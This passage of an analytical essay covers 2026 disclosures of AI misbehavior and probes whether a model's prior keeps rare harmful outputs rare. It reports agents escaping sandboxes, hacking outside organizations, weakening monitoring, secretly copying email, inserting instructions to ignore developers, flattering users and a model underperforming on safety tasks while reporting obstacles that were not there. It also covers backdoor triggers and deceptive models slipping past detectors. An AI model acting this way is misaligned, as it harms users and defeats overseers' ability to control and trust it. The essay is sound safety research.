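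OpenAI published no rate for the sycophancy, but the speed of the complaints suggests it was common. The case therefore isn't evidence about rare behavior, and sample size can't explain why testing missed it. If one reply in ten had been noticeably sycophantic, a test of 50 replies would have had a 99.5% chance of containing at least one. OpenAI said its automated tests and a small trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's tone was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release.

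The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought might have encouraged the flattery. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues later found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. A developer who looked for these conversations among those with poor ratings would tend to miss them.

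### Disclosures in 2026

OpenAI paused internal use of a model in July 2026 after the model repeatedly took actions its users hadn't authorized. OpenAI had built it for long tasks, and employees were using it for their own work when the incidents happened. In one, the model left its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to submit code to a public project. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system in place. The system caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. The replay tested the system only on failures OpenAI had already found, so it doesn't show how often the model misbehaved.

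Also in July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Because the agents were coordinating, the break-in could be counted as one incident or as several hundred misbehaving agents. It is an extreme case of the correlated failures that make averages misleading.

Anthropic searched its test records and found three cases in which its models had hacked into other organizations. PBS reported that the search covered more than 141,000 evaluation runs, which gives a rate of about one in 47,000, with a 95% interval from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. But a model could reach an outside organization only if its test environment had a route to the internet, which those environments weren't supposed to have. If only 1,000 of the runs had such a route, the rate among them would be about one in 333. The overall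 rate also can't be used to estimate how many cases would occur in a billion responses a day, since most users don't ask a model to break into computers.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also during evaluations.

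On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for publishing cases of misaligned behavior more regularly, along with six cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the cases included models hiding mistakes, inventing missing data and uploading files to public websites without asking. In one case, an unreleased model summarizing its own work added instructions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, but Fried and Sabin don't report how many it searched.

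According to the Lebanese broadcaster LBC Group, OpenAI found all six cases during training or evaluation and cautioned that they don't necessarily show how often its models behave this way. OpenAI says it observed them in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date two of the uploads to October and January. OpenAI may have discovered those uploads months after they happened.

Misbehavior in training can still harm the public. Parekh's commentary *AI* (2026), which collects press reports on the September disclosures, describes dozens of incidents in which OpenAI's agents sent data from training and testing systems to outside websites. The data included 53 images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT.

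Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models took problematic steps. Her sources were unnamed. The episodes came from internal testing and real use, and some of the testing was designed to make models misbehave. The episodes included failed and successful attempts, and most had caused no known harm.

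A total of that size could correspond to very different rates. A total of 20,000 episodes would be a rate of one in 50 if they occurred in a million test runs, but one in 4.5 million if they occurred in 90 days of public use at a billion responses a day. Mills reports that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so episodes in a small percentage of them could account for much of the total. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs on tasks that Anthropic had designed to be solvable only by escaping.

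OpenAI has since disclosed more cases. Ghaffary (2026) reported in October that agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for this (*Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran the scripts and that OpenAI was uncertain about the cause.

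| Disclosure | Where it happened | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-task model, July | Employees' own work | No rate |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | One incident, hundreds of agents |
| Anthropic's review of its tests, July | Evaluation | 3 cases in over 141,000 runs |
| GPT-5.6 deleting files, July | Public use | Several developers' reports |
| UK AI Security Institute, August | Evaluation | 19 actions |
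| OpenAI's first six cases, September | Training or evaluation | 6 cases |
| Episodes under review, September | Testing and real use | Tens of thousands |
| Weakened monitoring, October | Internal coding tasks | 2 tasks |

Of these, only the deletions and an unknown share of the episodes under review came from public use. The others are good evidence of what the models can do when they work for a long time with access to tools, but much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user will encounter the same behavior.

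### Who decides what the public learns

Companies choose most of what they disclose. In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it hadn't disclosed the episode publicly. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known about it for weeks. OpenAI said there was no clear standard for reporting such incidents.

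The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, so 17,000 posts were easy to spot. The same posts spread over busy websites might have gone unnoticed. Outsiders are also more likely to find behavior that leaves public traces than behavior confined to a company's systems or a private conversation.

Some reports go to governments before they reach the public, if they reach it at all. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when, according to Fortune (2026). European law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that OpenAI's agents had breached one of the agency's websites.

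Under OpenAI's new process, any employee can flag a suspected case. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, though more complex cases can take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership. This should make disclosure faster, but if the number of published cases rises, it will be hard to tell whether models are misbehaving more, monitoring has improved, or employees are more willing to report what they see.

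The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That figure is an allegation in a lawsuit. It is far higher than the six cases in OpenAI's first set and far lower than the tens of thousands that Mills reported, though all three numbers could be accurate. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organizations access to its internal models and monitoring data, which could let them check how it counts incidents.

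Tests designed to provoke misbehavior don't show how often it arises in real use, and their results depend on the testers' methods, access and resources, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. This Ukrainian news report covers OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), which discusses the limits of the company's methods. The report also describes an OpenAI study in which models that did more metagaming (reasoning about what their overseers want) obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. The tests made the models look worse, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness.

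### Failures that nobody notices

When an agent leaves its sandbox to submit code to a public project, its developers will probably find out. Zvi, a commentator on AI, points out that they might never learn of an escape for some other purpose. The known cases are therefore biased toward models that don't try to hide what they did.

Developers can search for failures that users haven't reported. OpenAI used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood had worsened, and then to check whether ChatGPT might have caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The method can find kinds of failure that nobody has listed, but it would tend to miss the flattering and affirming conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, because many of those users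 were pleased.

Some failures are visible only across multiple responses. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi, quotes an OpenAI report that researchers there noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when it worked on AI safety. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions. The researchers then gave Astra coding tasks that matched except in their descriptions, which presented some as safety research and others as work to make models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety tasks and about 16% on the others.

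Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically. He thought it more likely that the model treated the safety tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing them openly. Whatever the cause, a judge that reads one session at a time would probably classify it as an ordinary failed attempt at a hard problem. The researchers found the difference only by comparing average results on matching tasks, which they did because they already suspected a problem.

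## What scale does to the argument that a model's prior keeps it safe

The prior-anchoring argument is that outputs found by limited search stay safe because they are still probable under the model's prior. Many of the failures that developers have counted in public use, such as GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, are a problem for this argument because the model answered once and nobody searched among its outputs. Still, the argument has a mathematical basis, and some versions of it are sound.

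### The argument at its strongest

Developers train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, most of which people wrote for ordinary purposes, and then to give helpful replies and refuse dangerous requests. The resulting prior gives most of its probability to things a sensible person might write and very little to outputs such as a plan for seizing power. A system that draws a few responses from this prior and keeps the highest-scoring one will therefore usually end up with a good ordinary answer. A program that searched every possible output for the highest score could instead find one that scores well for a reason nobody foresaw.

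Suppose a system draws $n$ responses to a query and keeps one, by any rule at all. If the query's elicitation probability is $p$, the probability $p_n$ that the kept response shows the behavior satisfies

$$p_n \le n\,p.$$

Choosing one of 16 responses can therefore make a one-in-a-million behavior at most 16 times as common, even if the selection rule always picks the worst response.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives limits of this kind for a family of measures of how far selection moves a model from its prior. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an average over responses, the limit is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 when $n$ is 100. For the measure that depends only on the response whose probability rises the most, the limit is $\log n$, which is equivalent to the $n$-fold bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n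 alignment policy* (2024) compares the Kullback–Leibler limit with exact values and finds a small gap when $n$ is far below the number of equally likely responses.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction, since no well-known paper seems to defend all of it for language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) provides one part, showing that a common training method, which rewards good responses but penalizes distance from the original model, amounts to updating a prior on new evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the intuition that a system needs more optimization to discover a way of cheating than to do what its designers want. But it considers uniform limits on optimization unlikely to be worthwhile, because they would also make the system worse at planning and at carrying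 out its tasks.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor formalized the idea in "Quantilizers", a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by how useful they seem and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ (the top 10% if $q = 0.1$). *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer. The system could reduce cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness, but a quantilizer would be unlikely to do so if that action is rare under the base distribution.

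If $D(a)$ is the probability of an action under the base distribution, the quantilizer takes that action with a probability of at most $D(a)/q$. A quantilizer with $q = 1/n$ therefore has the same limit as best-of-$n$ selection. The limit on each action also limits the average harm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[\text{harm}].$$

At $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way. The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution's expected harm is still tolerable when multiplied by $1/q$.

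*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this argument with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, someone who picks at random will probably get a good one without inspecting any. The paper also raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the stated score differed from the designer's real aim. In a pinball game, for example, a program could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers forever. The quantilizers did better on the real aim than a program that maximized the stated score. Only one, with $q = 0.01$ in a task about a hopping robot, clearly beat imitation of the human players. Imitation did somewhat better in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which Taylor's guarantee applied.

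The quantilizer guarantee is weak for language models. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, a brief forum post, suggests treating them as quantilizers with a very low $q$, equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt. A model's answer resembles a sample from human text that begins with that prompt. If such text makes up a share $q$ of all human text, harm can be up to $1/q$ times as common in it as in human text generally. For a prompt with a probability of $10^{-30}$, the guarantee allows a factor of $10^{30}$, which is too loose to be useful. A developer therefore can't infer that a model's answers to a query are safe because most human text is harmless, and has to measure the query's own elicitation probability, as Angell and colleagues did.

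### From one case a day to a hundred

Suppose an event has a probability of $10^{-9}$ per response. If a system serves a billion answers a day and draws one response for each, the event occurs about once a day. If the system instead draws 100 responses for each answer and serves the one that scores highest, it draws 100 billion responses a day, and about 100 of them show the event. The chance that any given answer shows the event is still low, at most one in 10 million, but up to about 100 cases a day may reach users. All 100 reach users only if the scoring rule always prefers responses that show the event. If the rule ignores the event, users still see about one case a day.

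The bound limits the chance per answer, but the number of cases also grows with the number of answers, $N$, and its expected value is at most $N n p$.

Taylor's condition about tolerable harm can also fail without any search. If each event costs \$1 million, the average harm is a tenth of a cent per response, which seems negligible next to the value of a useful answer. The total is still \$1 million a day, or up to \$100 million with best-of-100 selection. If each event costs \$1 billion, the average harm is \$1 per response, which is probably more than a typical answer is worth, so the base distribution is too dangerous to use.

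Selecting at several points in a task weakens the bound further. If an agent takes nine steps and keeps the best of ten options at each, the bound allows the probability of a particular course of action to rise up to tenfold at every step, or a billionfold in total. A course that needs a one-in-ten choice at every step starts with a probability of one in a billion. Ten draws include such a choice about 65% of the time, so selection at every step could raise the probability of the whole course to about 2%. Choosing the best of ten complete runs could raise it only to one in 100 million. Carey avoids this problem by treating a whole strategy as a single action, so the guarantee covers a choice among complete runs but not a series of choices within one. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

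A model that can run code can also search without drawing many responses. A coding agent may write a program that tries a million candidate solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Writing that program has a high prior probability, but the model might almost never write the resulting solution directly. MIRI's announcement discusses a similar worry, that a cautious system might build an unrestricted optimizer to do its work. It argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if the base distribution makes such delegation bizarre, but coding agents routinely hand work to programs.

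### Closeness on average allows large changes in the tail

Developers also change models through reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses and so makes them more common. To stop the model from drifting too far, they often add a penalty for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. According to a note in a post by ARC, the distribution that best balances a score $s$ against such a penalty is

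$$P_{\text{new}}(o) \propto P(o)\,e^{s(o)/\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. A response with zero prior probability stays at zero, which fits the prior-anchoring argument. But a response that scores $10\kappa$ above the typical one becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to it. No fixed $n$ limits this factor.

A limit on the average divergence doesn't help much either, because training can spend the whole allowance on one behavior. If a behavior's probability goes from $p$ to $p'$ and nothing else changes, the divergence is

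$$p'\ln\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}.$$

Best-of-100 selection has a divergence from the prior of about 3.6 and can raise a probability of one in a billion to at most one in 10 million. By this formula, a model trained to the same divergence would be just as close to the prior on average, but could show the behavior in about 20% of responses.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They prove that a divergence penalty is not a reliable way to control an advanced agent if the original model is a predictor that learned from a trusted person's behavior. Roughly, the predictor has seen only a finite amount of that behavior, so it must give some probability to actions the person would never take, especially in unfamiliar situations. A capable reward-seeking agent could exploit those actions while adding little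 divergence. They say current systems are too weak to show this exact failure, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice. They propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", which would rule out actions the person might well refuse to take.

### Selection that users and agents add

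A developer who serves one response per query has no control over how users select among responses. A user who dislikes a reply can ask for another and stop at one they like. This is best-of-$n$ selection with the user as the scorer, and the $n$-fold bound applies with $n$ as the number of attempts. The selection is harmless when users want a better recipe, but someone who wants instructions for a poison will keep the response that the developer was trying to prevent.

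When people share the strangest replies online, they select from a much larger group. If a million people each get one reply, a one-in-a-million reply will probably occur at least once, and it may reach far more people than any ordinary reply does. If the prompt spreads with it and has a high probability of eliciting the behavior, the behavior stops being rare.

Agents that retry select for whatever passes their check. Suppose that each attempt at a task passes honestly with probability $a$ and passes by cheating with probability $c$. An agent that keeps trying until something passes will end with a cheating solution a share

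$$\frac{c}{a+c}$$

of the time. The table takes $c$ to be one in 10,000.

| Chance that an attempt passes honestly | Average number of attempts | Share of finished tasks that involve cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 909 | 9% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 100% |

The prior probability of cheating is the same in every row. The share of finished tasks that involve cheating is exactly this probability multiplied by the average number of attempts, so retrying reaches the limit set by the $n$-fold bound. The danger is greatest on tasks that the agent can't do honestly, which are also the tasks it will retry the most.

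Training on users' ratings changes the prior. If a developer trains each new model to imitate the highest-rated of ten responses from the previous one, a behavior that users like can become up to ten times as common in each round. After six rounds it could be a million times as common, even though no single round increased it more than tenfold. In 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flattering, and OpenAI thought a reward based on users' ratings might have contributed. This suggests that users don't always favor the behavior a developer wants.

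### Rare outputs that are not gibberish

One defense of the argument is that unlikely outputs are mostly junk, which is partly true. At most points in a response, thousands of tokens are very unlikely, and choosing one of them usually produces a typo or an odd word. A service can also filter out unlikely tokens. Dropping every token with a probability below 1% would stop a behavior that depends on a single one-in-a-billion token. But it would not stop a behavior that needs nine tokens in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, though the total probability is the same. A coherent harmful answer is likely to be of this second kind, because each word is a plausible continuation of the words before it.

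The harmful responses that Angell and colleagues found in thousands of draws support this. Their judge probably flagged some of these responses by mistake, but clearly not all of them.

Most rare outputs may still be mild. If one response in a million is bad, and 999 out of 1,000 bad responses do little harm, a service that produces a billion responses a day would produce 1,000 bad ones, one of them serious. Selection also makes the average rare output less relevant. Users regenerate gibberish, raters mark it down, and automatic checks reject it, so the rare outputs that remain are disproportionately coherent.

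### Steps that depend on one another

A better reply is that a catastrophe would take many unlikely steps. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an event that requires 20 features to be active in a model at once, each with a probability of one in 100. If the features are independent, the event has a probability of $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. Ten years at a billion responses a day, each chosen as the best of 100 samples, would involve about $4 \times 10^{14}$ draws, so the chance of the event happening even once would be about 4 in $10^{26}$. Scale and search together raise the probability by fewer than 15 powers of ten, which is too little to make an event likely if it really is this improbable.

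The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent. Suppose a harmful course of action takes five steps, each with a probability of one in 100. If they are independent, the whole sequence has a probability of one in 10 billion and would occur about once every ten days in a billion tasks a day. But a language model reads its own earlier output when it writes the next part. If the first odd step makes each later one as likely as not, the probability is

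$$0.01 \times 0.5^4 = 0.000625,$$

and the sequence occurs 625,000 times a day. The first step is as rare as before, and the entire difference comes from how easily the others follow.

Several things can make the steps likely to occur together. An agent that has told its user a small lie may go on to write whatever fits with the lie. A faulty system prompt can raise the probability of every step at once. A hidden goal would link the steps most strongly. The Alignment Research Center argues that a system can't cause a complex catastrophe by accident, but that one with harmful intentions would sometimes decide to cause one. The probability of all the steps occurring is then close to the probability of that decision, since the steps follow from it.

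Treating linked steps as independent can also mislead someone who has full access to the model. The Alignment Research Center describes a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function and whose second layer computes the same function again and checks that the answers match. The answers always match, but someone who estimates the probability of a match one layer at a time, and can't recognize the repeated function, will treat them as separate coin flips and get 50%.

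Checks outside the model are more likely to be independent of it. If a bank caps the size of a payment, the cap will hold regardless of what the agent wrote earlier. A person who must approve each step is a weaker check if they see only the agent's own summary.

### Average harm and the single disaster

The prior-anchoring argument works best when only average harm matters. Alignment researchers call a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions makes much difference. A developer can then observe failures, retrain the model and accept the losses in the meantime. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong refund once in a million responses, each mistake costs \$20, and a fix takes a week. The service makes about 7,000 mistakes before the fix, at a total cost of \$140,000. If every answer had been the best of 16, the cost would have been at most \$2.24 million. A large company could afford either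 amount, and it can calculate the larger one in advance from the $n$-fold bound.

Retraining corrects only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An AI system could therefore cause serious harm through thousands of low-stakes decisions if people don't understand them well enough to recognize them as bad.

In a high-stakes situation, one failure may do irreversible damage before anyone can retrain the model, so what matters is the probability of at least one failure. Even a tiny probability per response can make this too high. At a billion responses a day, an event with a probability of one in a trillion per response has about a 31% chance of happening at least once in a year. If best-of-100 selection raises the event's probability a hundredfold, which is the worst case, it is practically certain to happen. To keep the annual risk below 1%, the probability per response must be no higher than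 about 3 in $10^{14}$ without selection, or 3 in $10^{16}$ in the worst case with it.

### Estimating the tail and training against it

The Alignment Research Center proposes to estimate such probabilities without first finding an example. It defines a catastrophe as something that must never happen, such as the end of all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable but not catastrophic in this sense. In the main example, an AI engineering assistant suggests actions for various projects, and a second program, the catastrophe detector, checks whether an action would cause harm on a huge scale.

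Developers usually rely on adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that cause bad behavior and the developer trains the model on whatever the team finds. The Alignment Research Center argues that this may fail because users will try inputs the team never considered, attackers may spend more effort than the team did, and the model may suspect it is in training and behave well for that reason. It therefore suggests treating the red team as a process that generates inputs and estimating how likely that process is to produce one that causes a catastrophe, even if it hasn't done so yet.

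Its account also points out that a harmful model could act at a constant low rate, even if it couldn't tell tests from real use. If the rate were one in 10 billion, a billion training samples would have about a 10% chance of including a harmful response, so the model would probably get through training undetected. In a year of deployment at a billion responses a day, it would act harmfully about 36 times.

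ARC explains that if a good enough estimate of the risk is a differentiable function of the model's weights, a developer can train the model to lower that estimate. Training against an importance sampling estimate is almost the same as adversarial training, because importance sampling has to find bad inputs first. Training against an estimate based on activations could in principle reduce the probability of a failure that nobody has ever seen.

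The estimates wouldn't need to be precise. If a benign model would cause a disaster with probability $10^{-40}$ and a deceptive one would slip up with probability $10^{-12}$, an estimate wrong by a factor of a million would still separate them. The detector may be a harder problem. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless action in 10 billion, false alarms will outnumber that deceptive model's slips by 100 to 1. If the detector could never recognize certain catastrophic actions, and the model knows which ones, the model can choose those and look safe. The Alignment Research Center says it doesn't yet know how to build a detector that avoids both problems.

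The estimation methods are also at an early stage. The Alignment Research Center's simplest approach models a network's activations one layer at a time, and the center considers it fundamentally flawed, partly because of the linked errors in the coin-flip example. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes estimating the likelihood of rare but dangerous behavior.

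Training against an estimate could also backfire, because if the estimate is imperfect, training may lower it without lowering the real probability. *Embedded Agency* warns that failures in which a system games its measure may not appear until the optimization is powerful enough. Early success with small models would therefore be weak evidence that the method is safe for large ones.

### A trigger missing from every test

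A harmful behavior may depend on a condition that no test includes. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. In tests set in earlier years, the behavior's probability could be zero, and the $n$-fold bound would then be $n \times 0 = 0$ however many samples the system draws. When 2032 arrives, the probability could jump to 1 for every copy of the model on the same day, without any search. The bound doesn't apply to this jump because it compares responses to the same query, and the queries have changed.

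The trigger need not involve deception. Wu and Hilton note that a shift between training and real use can make poor worst-case behavior much more likely, and they give this as a general reason to care about rare outputs. An ordinary change, such as a new tool, could do this by accident.

ARC suggests building a set of test inputs broad enough that anything the model might meet in use has at least a small probability of appearing, and then estimating the probability of a catastrophe over that set. If one test input in a million mentioned the year 2032, the estimated probability of the behavior would be about one in a million. Testers could find a trigger that common by brute force, and a good estimator might detect much rarer ones.

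Testing fails if testers can't produce the trigger. The Alignment Research Center imagines a model whose trigger is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts someone will eventually solve. Testers can't include the solution because they don't know it. The Center hopes eventually to build estimates that use all the information the model has about its future inputs, but nobody has such a method.

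### The versions that survive

The argument survives as a calculation for failures that do limited harm and happen often enough to measure. If $h$ is the harm of one case, the expected harm from $N$ answers, each chosen once from $n$ samples, is at most

$$N\,n\,p\,h.$$

With a billion answers a day, best-of-4 selection, a rate of one in 10 million and \$10 of harm per case, the limit is \$4,000 a day. The developer can check the rate against live traffic, which should contain about 100 cases a day without selection, and update it as users and queries change. The limit covers one choice among complete responses, but not repeated choices within a task, programs that search on the model's behalf, or later training on the responses that users preferred.

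The argument also holds for outputs so improbable that no realistic amount of use would produce them, such as the event with a probability of $10^{-40}$. But sampling can't show that an event belongs in this group. Someone has to establish that its steps are independent, which they wouldn't be if the model had a goal of its own or tended to continue in the direction it started.

Closeness to the prior does not by itself show that a model is safe from causing a single irreversible disaster. Keeping the annual risk below 1% with best-of-100 selection requires the prior probability of a disastrous response to be no more than about 3 in $10^{16}$. Researchers have checked their estimates for whole responses by brute force only down to about one in 100,000. Confidence about the remaining ten orders of magnitude has to come from elsewhere, such as limits on what the system can do or an understanding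 of how the model produces its outputs.
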